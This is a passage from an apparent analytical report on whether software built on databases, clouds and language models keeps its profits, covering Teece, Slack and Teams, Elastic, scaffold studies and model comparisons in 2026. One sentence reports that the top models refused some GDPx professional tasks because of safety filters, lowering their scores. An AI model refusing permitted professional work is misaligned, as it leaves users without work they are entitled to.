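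Writing the program is easier than working out what it should do when 480 towels arrive instead of 500, or who should approve the invoice when the manager is away. Evans told Stratechery that the hard part of such a product was always finding the problem, solving it in the right way and getting companies to buy the solution, not writing the code. In a newsletter quoted by Big Medium, he adds that the users of successful software generally hadn't seen the problem themselves.

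After five years the program also holds the history of every invoice and connects to the chain's bank and accounting system. Its maker employs people to sell it, answer questions and take the blame when a payment goes missing. Evans gives the example of Everlaw, which sells software for sorting through documents in lawsuits. Lawyers want a finished product with a support team and "a throat to choke", and won't assemble one from Amazon's translation and text-analysis services. Evans thought Everlaw had no reason to fear competition from Amazon's cloud business but might have some reason to fear Microsoft.

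This protection is weaker for occasional jobs. A company will pay for a dedicated tool if it runs the same process three times a day with a billion dollars at stake, but it will use a spreadsheet or, now, a language model for a one-off question.

The count of 350 to 450 applications has the same selection problem as the lists of absorbed products, because it includes only applications still in use. It also doesn't measure their makers' profits. At least one database company did want those profits. Oracle sold its own business applications, then spent about $16 billion in 2005 and 2006 to buy two application makers, PeopleSoft and Siebel, paying their shareholders for the companies' future profits.

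Application makers have also absorbed functions of their platforms. Many of SAP's customers ran its business software on Oracle's database, although Oracle was one of SAP's main rivals. In 2010 SAP introduced its own database, and it later made its newest business software run only on that database.

### Profit and scarcity

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why innovating firms often earn little while imitators, customers and other companies benefit. He argues that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the innovation and who owns its complementary assets, meaning everything else needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and servicing. Some of these assets are generic, like a factory that can make any brand of running shoe. Others are specialized, and a firm can't quickly buy or build them. If an innovation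 is easy to copy, most of the profit can go to whoever controls the specialized assets.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, uses the body scanner as its main example. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed extensive training and servicing to use it, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already had those services and could reverse-engineer the scanner. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

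In the hotel chain's case, the code is easy to copy, but the database is a generic asset. Oracle, IBM and Microsoft all sell databases that use SQL, and PostgreSQL and MySQL are free. The invoice program's maker has the scarcer assets, including the worked-out process, the connections and the trained users. By Teece's reasoning, most of the profit should stay with the maker.

Mobile networks are a good test of this idea, because phones are of little use without them. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) argues that profits go to bottlenecks, which are assets in high demand that few firms can supply. American networks were not a bottleneck, because several national networks competed on price and each had to pay for new equipment with every generation of technology. Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through AT&T until 2011, when it introduced a version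 for Verizon. The phone operating systems were the bottleneck, since Apple and Google had no comparable competitors.

Teece compares companies' market values with the cost of replacing their assets to show who was winning. In mid-2009 the ratio was 3.1 for Apple, 0.5 for the network operator Sprint, and 0.73 on average for large American companies. But RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, had the highest ratio, 6.2, and its phone business collapsed within a few years, so the ratios were a poor guide to later profits.

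TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, is an essential supplier with few competitors. In 2024 it had revenue of about $90 billion and a gross margin of 56%, so it earned far more than an ordinary supplier would. But it has little influence over which phones or programs succeed, and since its founding in 1987 it has promised not to sell chips of its own design. Customers can therefore give it their designs without creating a competitor, an assurance Intel's partners also wanted.

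Scarcity has made TSMC rich, but its customers have stayed profitable. Apple, one of the largest, made a profit of $93.7 billion in its 2024 financial year, more than TSMC's revenue from all its customers. Apple also controls a bottleneck, the iPhone's operating system. When two firms each own something the other needs, scarcity alone doesn't determine how they divide the profit. Teece notes that ARM, whose designs are in nearly every phone's processor, kept its royalties fairly low because its customers were under pressure on price.

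### When one layer becomes a commodity

The business scholar Clayton Christensen explained shifts in profit by asking which part of a product still isn't good enough. While computers were too slow and unreliable for most users, the firm that designed the whole machine had an advantage, and IBM had about 70% of the market and 95% of its profits. Once ordinary computers were good enough, makers could assemble them from standard parts, and rivals could usually match any new machine. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, a 2001 article by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, describes how Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the processor and operating system for IBM's PC, then captured most of the industry's profits.

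Christensen applied the idea to software in a 2004 talk, reproduced in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). He claimed that when one layer becomes a commodity, the layer next to it becomes more distinctive and more profitable. For example, Google ran its search engine on Linux, a free operating system that it could adapt to its needs. MySQL could serve the same purpose for applications that needed a database. This resembles Spolsky's advice about making complements cheap, but in Christensen's account the cheap layer may appear without anyone planning it.

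In the same talk Christensen forecast that mobile phones would become standard products assembled from other firms' parts, leaving Motorola to make money from chips and Nokia from its operating system. Three years later Apple released the iPhone, whose hardware and software it had designed together, and went on to earn a large share of the industry's profits. Android phones did follow the forecast. Their makers bought similar chips, used Google's operating system and lost most of their profits to competition.

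Christensen's defenders can answer that phones in 2007 were not yet good enough, so an integrated design still had an advantage, but they could give the same kind of answer after any failed forecast. The idea is testable only if someone measures in advance whether customers will still pay extra for a better version of a layer. Even if they won't, the next layer earns more only if it is hard to copy. Otherwise users get the benefit, as they did in the earlier example when two platform owners gave away the same application.

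### Snowflake, Dropbox and Spotify

Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a database for analyzing large amounts of business information. It started on Amazon's cloud, where Amazon already sold a competing product called Redshift. Snowflake let customers add computing power without buying more storage, and in 2019 Amazon gave Redshift a similar ability. Snowflake kept growing, and its revenue rose 43% to $1.74 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*).

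Snowflake expects product revenue of $6.23 billion in the year to January 2027, with an adjusted gross margin of 73.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026). That implies direct costs of about $1.65 billion, mostly for cloud computing, so cloud companies get perhaps a quarter of what customers pay Snowflake for these products. The forecast margin is below the 76% Snowflake reported for the quarter to October 2025, possibly because its new AI products cost more to run.

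Amazon also has less reason to drive out Snowflake than Microsoft had to drive out Netscape, because Amazon would lose Snowflake's fees, just as OpenAI would have lost Copy.ai's. At the end of January 2026, Snowflake had committed to pay its suppliers at least $2.68 billion over the following years, mainly for cloud services and other subscriptions, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts. Snowflake also runs on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so it can move some of its spending away from Amazon. In December 2026 it committed to pay Microsoft several billion dollars over about five years.

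A company with a healthy gross margin can still lose money, however. Snowflake lost $228.8 million in the quarter to October 2026. For the previous quarter, Pulse 2.0's *Snowflake* reports an operating loss of $263 million under standard accounting rules, but an operating profit of $237 million by the company's own adjusted measure, which leaves out costs such as pay in shares. Competition from Amazon's Redshift has not taken away Snowflake's gross margin, but it may be one reason Snowflake has to spend so much on engineers and salespeople. Part of the loss could then come from an investment squeeze.

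Dropbox stores people's files and keeps copies on all their devices. Steve Jobs tried to buy it in 2009 and, according to its co-founder Drew Houston, dismissed it as a feature instead of a product. Apple, Google and Microsoft all went on to include file storage with their systems, but Dropbox still made a profit of $452 million on revenue of $2.55 billion in 2024. Its roughly 18 million paying users could share files between Windows, Macs, iPhones and Android phones.

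The bundled services probably did limit Dropbox's growth. Its revenue rose by only 2% in 2024, and that October it cut a fifth of its staff. Amazon, its original cloud supplier, had much less effect. Around 2015 Dropbox moved most of its customers' files from Amazon's cloud to its own data centers, which it said saved about $75 million over two years. Its gross margin doubled from 33% in 2015 to 67% in 2017, partly because of the move.

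Spotify survived competition from Apple Music, which Apple has included on iPhones since 2015. Apple also took up to 30% of the price of subscriptions bought through its App Store, so Spotify had to pay its competitor or send customers to its own website. Spotify's paying subscribers still rose from 20 million in June 2015 to 263 million at the end of 2024. It works on nearly every kind of phone, speaker and games console, and its recommendations improve the more each listener uses it.

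Record companies have taken more of Spotify's revenue than Apple has, because they own the scarcest asset in the business, the rights to famous songs. In 2024, its first full year of profit, Spotify had revenue of €15.7 billion, direct costs of about €11 billion (mostly music royalties) and an operating profit of about €1.4 billion. Listeners expect to find every famous song, and for many of those songs only one of three large music groups can grant the rights. Apple has to pay for these rights too, which makes it harder for Apple to undercut Spotify.

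### Slack against Microsoft Teams

Slack sold companies a popular app for messaging in shared channels. Microsoft launched Teams, a competing app, in 2017 and included it in most business subscriptions to Office 365 at no extra charge. A company with 1,000 employees paying $8 a month per person for Slack could therefore save $96,000 a year by switching. In late 2019 Slack had about 12 million daily users and Teams had 20 million. A year later, after the pandemic had sent office workers home, Teams had 115 million.

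Slack had many of the strengths that protected Dropbox. It worked on every major operating system, connected to thousands of other programs and stored years of messages. But a company's employees all need to use the same messaging program, so its IT department could move everyone to Teams with a single decision. That department usually already had a contract and a support line with Microsoft. In Teece's terms, Microsoft owned the specialized assets, and messaging was fairly easy to copy.

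Microsoft did this as the owner of an office suite. Slack ran on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's own workplace communication product, Chime, did badly. Amazon agreed in 2020 to give its employees Slack, and it closed Chime in February 2026. Slack's cloud supplier was therefore much less dangerous to it than a company that already sold software to the same customers. Evans made the same distinction between Amazon and Microsoft when discussing Everlaw.

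We can't easily tell how much Slack lost to Teams, because without Teams it might have grown faster and stayed independent. Its revenue still grew by 43% to $903 million in the year to January 2021, though it had never made an annual profit. Salesforce then bought it for about $27.7 billion, so its shareholders did much better than people might expect from the cautionary tale of Netscape.

The evidence that Microsoft gained is better for Teams than for most of the Windows cases. In 2022 Microsoft raised the price of many Office subscriptions and cited Teams as one of the features it had added. One common business plan went from $20 to $23 a month per person. Microsoft had added many other features over the previous decade, so nobody can say how much of the $3 increase was for Teams.

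Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020. In September 2025 Microsoft formally committed to selling versions of its office suites without Teams for €1 to €8 a month less. The lower price avoided the main weakness of the media player remedy, which had let Microsoft charge the same for the version without the player. But by then most large companies had chosen a messaging program and had little reason to switch.

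### Amazon and open-source databases

Teece's theory suggests that companies that release open-source software should be especially vulnerable, since anyone may copy it. Elastic developed Elasticsearch, a free program for searching large collections of text and computer records, and planned to earn money from support and extra features. In 2015 Amazon began renting out a hosted version. Customers could add it to an existing Amazon account in a few minutes, and the license did not require Amazon to pay Elastic.

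In October 2018 MongoDB, which makes a database of the same name, adopted a new license that required any firm selling the database as a service to publish the code for the entire service, including its tools for backups and monitoring. Three months later Amazon released DocumentDB, which did not use the newly licensed code. DocumentDB accepted many of the same commands as MongoDB, so customers could move some programs to it without rewriting them.

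When Elastic changed its license in 2021, Amazon took the last version released under the old terms and developed it separately as OpenSearch. The new license therefore couldn't remove the competitor or bring back its customers, but it stopped Amazon from using Elastic's later improvements for free. Amazon had to pay for more of its own development, which gave Elastic a better chance of staying ahead. In 2024 Elastic offered its code under an open-source license again, and its founder, Shay Banon, said Amazon was by then fully invested in its own version.

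| Company | Revenue around the first license change | Later revenue | Later net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | $267 million, year to January 2019 | $2.0 billion, year to January 2025 | Loss of $129 million |
| Elastic | $608 million, year to April 2021 | $1.48 billion, year to April 2025 | Loss of $108 million |

The licenses don't explain all of Elastic's and MongoDB's growth. Demand for databases was rising, and both companies also built their own hosted services. MongoDB's service, Atlas, runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and brings in about 70% of the company's revenue. Customers who use more than one cloud can keep the same database on each, which Amazon's version doesn't offer. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much it earned from its copies of their products, or how much of that money Elastic and MongoDB would otherwise have collected.

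### Conditions for survival

These companies are too few and too famous to establish a general rule, but they suggest conditions to check for a product built on an AI model.

| Condition | What to measure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The maker can change suppliers | Cost and quality after moving some customers to another model | Dropbox left Amazon's cloud, and Snowflake uses several |
| Code is a small part of what customers pay for | Renewals and prices after someone offers the same basic function free | Everlaw sells a complete service, while anyone could copy Elastic's early code |
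| No rival already sells a suite to the same buyer | The share of customers who already pay for a bundle that could include the function | Slack failed this test |
| Customers need it to work across competing platforms | The share who use it with two or more of them | Dropbox, Spotify and MongoDB |
| The owner of the scarcest asset can't take most of the margin | Gross margin after that owner raises its price | Spotify pays most of its revenue for music |

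The first condition protects a maker from its supplier but not from a company like Microsoft. Even if Slack had moved to another cloud, it would still have lost customers to Teams. The third condition therefore matters most for products that nearly every office worker wants. For specialized products, such as software for handling hospitals' insurance claims, the second probably matters more, because few suites include the necessary process and connections.

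Survival, growth and profit need to be measured separately. Dropbox earned a steady profit after its growth had nearly stopped, while Snowflake grew quickly and lost money. A fair test would score AI products on the conditions that kept database and cloud products profitable before a model company adds the AI products' function, then compare their renewals, prices and operating profits two or three years later. If high-scoring products did no better than the rest, databases and clouds would be a poor guide to AI.

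## Is a language model a platform like an operating system?

A new version of a language model can often do work that used to need an application, even if nobody at the model company knew about that application. A database, by contrast, can't approve invoices until somebody writes the code for it. This makes models better than operating systems at absorbing functions, but it doesn't necessarily give their owners the power that Microsoft had over PC software.

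### How a model absorbs a function

When Microsoft wanted MS-DOS to compress disks, it had to choose that function and pay programmers to write it, and the resulting code could only compress disks. A model company instead starts by training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. It then trains the model on tasks, such as following instructions or using software, by adjusting the model's parameters to make successful answers more likely. Training on some tasks often improves performance on others. A model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at writing product descriptions of exactly 50 words, so an application no longer needs its own code for trimming them.

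This changes which functions are worth absorbing. Suppose an operating system owner has to spend $3 million to copy any program. It would earn $10 million from copying each of ten popular programs, but only $100,000 from each of a thousand specialized ones, so it copies only the popular ones. A model company may get rough versions of all 1,010 as a by-product of training a better model. A small market, which protected many PC programs, therefore offers less protection from a model.

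A model company also has a harder time promising not to compete with the businesses that build on its models. Intel could reassure its partners by staying out of their markets. A model company can promise not to sell a legal research product, but it can't easily promise that its next model won't do legal research well.

However, rival companies train their models on similar text and tasks, so the models tend to gain the same abilities within months of each other. As in the file-search example, no company can charge much extra for a new ability. Trained abilities are also less dependable than written code, which does the same thing every time. A model may read 95 leases correctly and misread five, and nobody can predict which ones it will misread.

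### A program for questioning a PDF

Suppose a landlord wants to know how much notice a tenant must give under a 300-page lease. At 400 words a page, the lease has 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. In early 2023 many such products used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, including its answer. The program therefore had to work in steps:

1. It extracted the text and split it into about 320 passages of 500 tokens each.
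2. A second model turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings got similar numbers.
3. The program turned the question into numbers too, and retrieved the four passages that matched it best.
4. It pasted the question and those passages into a prompt template, which told the model to answer only from the passages, cite a page and admit when the answer wasn't there.
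5. It checked the format of the answer, made sure that any quotation really appeared in the lease, and tried again if something was wrong.

If page 12 required two months' notice and an amendment on page 280 changed it to three, the program might retrieve only page 12. The model would then wrongly answer "two months" and quote page 12 accurately to support it.

Longer context removed the need to split a single lease. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that could each read a million tokens at once, enough for six such leases. Better instruction following cut most prompt templates to a few sentences and made badly formatted answers rare. Model companies also trained their models to use tools. A model with a search tool can look up "notice", see a reference to an amendment and search again, while the old program searched only once.

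| Part of the program | What made it less necessary | Where it still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and embedding | Longer context | Collections of thousands of documents |
| Fixed retrieval | Longer context and trained tool use | Fast, cheap answers |
| Prompt template | Better instruction following | A company's own rules, which the model can't guess |
| Checking | Better instruction following (for the format) | Quotations and figures that people will rely on |

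The old method of retrieving passages is still much cheaper. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, as $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the whole lease costs $1.28 per question, while reading four passages costs 1.6 cents. Model companies usually charge less for text the model has recently read, which narrows the gap. But a firm that answers thousands of questions a day may keep its retrieval code to save money, long after the model can work without it.

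### How much a scaffold still adds

All of these parts belong to the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that an application puts around a model. Researchers who measure what a scaffold adds usually call it a harness. They can do this by running the same model in several scaffolds, and they mostly use coding tasks because automatic tests can check the results.

The choice of scaffold mattered a great deal with older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 23.2% of a set of software bugs in one scaffold and 38.8% in another, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

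Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven newer models in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model only one tool, a command line. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because a model may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next.

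Repeating a run on 45 hard bugs typically changed the outcome for 13% of them. Switching scaffolds also changed the outcome for 13%, while switching models changed it for 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 or 37 of the bugs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Some pairings did make a difference. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, probably because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard bugs. Other researchers have reported larger gaps, but these are hard to interpret. In one study that Liu and Han review, the scores of five scaffolds with the same model differed by up to 27 points, but one of the five scored either 19.1% or 73.4% depending on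 how well it was connected to the test.

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most systems now solve nearly all of these tasks, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. But even on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold. A weaker model, Inkling, solved between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold.

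Scaffolds affect cost more than success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that, with the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points but tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Some of that gap may come from the scaffolds counting tokens differently. Liu and Han found, using vendors' prices, that costs differed by anywhere from under 10% to about four times, depending on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each fixed bug cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many bugs it fixed. An application maker charging 5 yuan per fix would keep 0.72 yuan with Claude Code and 3.64 yuan with OpenCode.

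Scaffolds seem to help most when a model lacks some ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which software for managing context nearly doubled a small model's score when it could read only 20,000 tokens at once. They also report that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that capable models did just as well with only a command line, at lower cost. One would expect this pattern if models were learning during training to do what scaffolds had done for them.

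These tests leave out much of what an application does. The agents started with the right files and didn't need anyone's permission to change them. The hotel chain's invoice program has to find the delivery record and identify the manager who can approve the payment.

### The case for models as mere infrastructure

Benedict Evans doubts that absorbing functions will give model companies much power. He uses "power" to mean the ability to make customers and developers use one company's system more than anyone else's, regardless of what the system does. Windows had this power through its network effect. Evans finds nothing similar in language models in his February 2026 essay.

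About half a dozen organizations had models of roughly equal ability at the time, and they overtook one another every few weeks. Gaining customers doesn't make OpenAI's model more useful to existing ones, so a leader's advantage doesn't grow by itself. Users of a product built on a model usually don't know which model it is, just as people using Snapchat don't care which cloud it runs on. The product's developer can therefore change models without asking users to install anything.

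Changing models is technically much easier than moving a program from Windows to a Macintosh. Liu and Han, for example, ran other companies' models inside Claude Code using software that translated the requests. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, and found that applications commonly used several models at once. He also found that some new models mainly took customers from rivals while others attracted new demand, which suggests that developers don't regard models as identical.

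Evans thinks chatbots are as hard to tell apart as browsers. He says the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and combining the address bar with search. When products are this similar, companies compete through brand and distribution, where Google and Meta have an advantage over OpenAI. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users in February, but only 5% of them paid. At least 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day.

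In his May slides, *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) adds that chat is a poor interface for general use and that model companies can't build all the applications people need. Model companies could charge high prices while demand exceeded supply, but he considers lasting pricing power unlikely. Without it, the market would resemble the earlier example of two identical platforms, in which the application maker earned the whole $36 million.

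Evans calls this a provisional thesis and names developments that could overturn it. If a model kept learning from its users, more users would make it better, which would be a network effect. Training could also become so expensive that only a few companies remained, as happened with large airliners. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, likewise argues that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market despite fierce competition among the leading companies.

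### Are the models still similar?

Evans's premise that models are similar held up better for everyday use than for difficult work. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on an index that combines nine sets of tests. Fable 5.2 scored high partly because it used a lot of computing power. According to O'Shei, it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

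Other leading models were much closer together. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of general ability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them. But models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower in software engineering.

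The leading models also tied on practical work in October. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and both scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks, so the tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good. A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two successors topped Epoch's index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

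GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, separated the models more clearly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic. The top two models refused some tasks because of safety filters, which lowered their scores. These two companies were therefore ahead on hard work that month, but their order depended on the test, since Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index.

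How similar two models look depends on how hard the tasks are. Dan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on 591 coding tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30. Only a customer with problems like those 51 has a reason to pay extra for Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't find Fable 5.2 appreciably better for most purposes than even Anthropic's own Opus 5.5.

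A company with the best model for hard work can charge more for it, but only until a rival catches up. SemiAnalysis, Kan and colleagues' publication, predicted Gemini's demise earlier in 2026 but admitted by November that it had been wrong. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is only six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 well below Fable 5.1, even though 5.2 was the better model. Anthropic's costs may have fallen, but a company with Microsoft's hold on its customers would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

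### When the model does the whole job

The case against Evans is strongest if a model can replace an application, not just absorb one of its features. People still needed a word processor after MS-DOS gained disk compression. An AI agent, by contrast, could read the hotel chain's towel invoice, find the order and delivery record, ask the manager for approval and enter the payment in the accounting system. The chain might then stop paying for its invoice program, even though the model contains no invoice feature.

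OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, do research and test websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Models do less well on complete projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often they can finish freelance jobs, such as architectural drawings and animated videos, to a standard a paying client would accept. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. Better scaffolds may explain part of the increase. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

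If the client can't tell which projects succeeded, somebody has to check all of them, which makes a success rate of 15.8% less useful than it sounds. An application can do some of that checking. The invoice program, for example, can block any payment larger than the order allows, whatever the model outputs. But routine steps in a business process are usually easier than whole freelance projects, so agents may replace simple applications much sooner than they replace architects.

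An application can also lose revenue without losing its function. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 50 employees to use a customer database. If an agent takes over most of the updating, only ten employees may still need accounts, and the database maker's revenue drops from $5,000 a month to $1,000, even though the database does the same work. The model company gets some of the $4,000 through usage fees and the customer keeps the rest, unless the database maker starts charging for the agent's access.

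### Memory and connected apps

OpenAI also lets other companies' apps work inside ChatGPT. Someone who asks for a three-bedroom house can see listings from a property site without leaving the conversation. The site provides a description of what its app can do, the model decides when to call it, and the app returns results to display. OpenAI has suggested that people could use their ChatGPT accounts to link many such services. Evans agrees that this could create a network effect.

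Evans doubts that it will work as well as it did for Windows. Complicated purchases soon produce exceptions that need the seller's own screens. Sellers also want to keep their customers to themselves, and he writes that "no-one wants to be someone else's dumb API call". He says the grocery delivery service Instacart makes all of its profit from showing ads, so it has a lot to lose if people order through a chatbot. Developers also need much less code to support both ChatGPT and Gemini than to write separate iPhone and Android apps.

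Memory keeps users in a different way, because a chatbot that remembers their diet, job and writing style saves them from explaining these again. Evans calls this stickiness rather than a network effect, since one user's memories don't help anyone else. If the memories are worth $5 a month to a user, the company can charge up to $5 a month more than an equally good rival before that user leaves. A new user has no memories to lose and will choose the cheaper or better product. Existing users can also ask a chatbot to write down what it knows about them and then give the answer to a competing chatbot, though they might lose some detail.

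Applications can collect this kind of knowledge too. GV's *Long Live the Wrapper* argues that the better ones build up information about each user over time and own the customer relationship. GV, Google's venture capital arm, invests in startups, so it has an interest in this view. But a tax program that has kept a family's returns for ten years probably knows more about its finances than a general chatbot does.

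A chatbot might gain power over its apps even without a network effect. If five grocers connect to ChatGPT and a user just asks for milk, the model chooses which one gets the order. OpenAI could charge grocers for priority, much as Google charges for advertisements above its search results. But it would need to keep users' trust, because they could take the same request to Gemini.

### Training a model with its scaffold

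A model company might also have an advantage because it can train its model in its own scaffold. The best evidence for this comes from small models. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained on recordings of agents at work, mostly in a single scaffold. One model solved 49.7% of tasks in its training scaffold and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode, largely because OpenCode couldn't read its commands.

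Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to the extra training, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But one of the original models lost a larger share of its score than the first model did, falling from 29% to 8%. Some of the loss is probably because mini-SWE-agent is difficult for any small model.

They also moved part of a scaffold's job into a model. They recorded 576 successful repairs in which a model planned its work before starting, then used these records to train a smaller model. The smaller model improved even in scaffolds it hadn't trained in. Planning had become an ability of the model, so other firms' scaffolds could benefit from it.

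For the strongest models, the advantage of a matching scaffold seems small. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, a difference that could have been due to chance. The advantage in speed may be greater. OpenAI updated its coding product, Codex, alongside GPT-6 Astra and reported that the two together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. But the maker of Devin, a competing coding agent, put Astra into its own scaffold on the day of release, so OpenAI wasn't the only company to benefit from the model's part in that improvement.

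### What survives of the comparison

| | Operating system | Language model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How it absorbs functions | Its owner writes them one at a time | Training can add many at once, often to rival models too |
| Moving an application to a rival | The maker may have to rewrite it | The maker changes the requests and tests the results |
| Network effect | Strong, through programs and users | None clear so far, though apps inside chatbots could create one |
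| Customers' awareness | They choose the system themselves | They choose a chatbot, but rarely the model inside another product |
| Cost of one more use | Almost nothing | The model company pays for computing each time |

The cost of each request, shown in the last row, limits how freely a model company can give functions away. In the first file-search example, the system owner spent $3 million once and could then supply all five million users at no further cost. If each of those users made 100 model requests a month at one cent per request, the model company would spend $60 million a year. It could limit free use or give free users a weaker model, but either choice would leave room for a paid application.

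OpenAI has two platforms. Its API is closer to a database or a cloud service than to an operating system, because developers choose it and can replace it without their customers noticing. ChatGPT has its own users, which makes it a more plausible successor to Windows. It would start to have similar power if developers could reach enough customers through ChatGPT to build apps for it alone, and people then chose it over a better chatbot to get those apps.

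## What has happened to products built on language models?

Products built on language models have only about five years of history, and most of their makers are private companies that publish no accounts. These companies usually announce annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a firm's monthly sales rose steadily from $1 million in January to $12 million in December, its annualized revenue would be $144 million, though it took in only $78 million that year. The figure also leaves out the cost of running the models.

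### Jasper and the custom GPTs

Jasper reportedly took in about $45 million in 2021, its first year, and expected about $75 million in 2022. In October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, investors valued it at $1.5 billion. By July 2023 Jasper was laying off staff. In September 2023 it replaced its chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, and it reportedly cut its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30%.

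Jasper's lower forecast doesn't mean that its sales fell. Jasper also faced competition from products other than ChatGPT. Any competitor could buy the same model from OpenAI, and during 2023 Google, Microsoft, Notion and Canva added writing tools to programs that marketers already used. Even if OpenAI had only sold API access, Jasper would have struggled to keep charging $80 a month for text that so many other products could produce.

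Jasper survived by selling to marketing departments at larger companies, which want a consistent house style and help planning campaigns as well as text. Copy.ai switched to selling software for sales teams, and Fullcast, which makes sales-planning software, bought it in October 2025. Both firms had to find a new product within about three years of ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI's custom GPTs were a less successful attempt to take over what wrappers did. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, uploaded files and sometimes a connection to another service. Paying users could make one without writing code. OpenAI reported more than three million custom GPTs by the time its store for them opened in January 2024, but few attracted regular users.

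People who made custom GPTs had little reason to improve them. They couldn't charge for them in the store, and OpenAI's promised payments started as a trial with a small group of American makers. Anyone could imitate a good GPT by writing similar instructions. Microsoft let consumers build their own versions of its Copilot chatbot in early 2024 and announced within months that it would withdraw the feature.

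Custom GPTs did better inside companies. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that about a fifth of its enterprise customers' messages went through custom GPTs or Projects, a similar feature for keeping instructions and files together. An employee who sets one up for colleagues already earns a salary, so they don't need a share of OpenAI's revenue.

### Eleven plugins and $285 billion

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work using the files and programs on a person's computer. At the end of the month it added 11 plugins for particular kinds of work. The legal plugin could review contracts, check whether work complied with regulations, and sort non-disclosure agreements by how much attention they needed.

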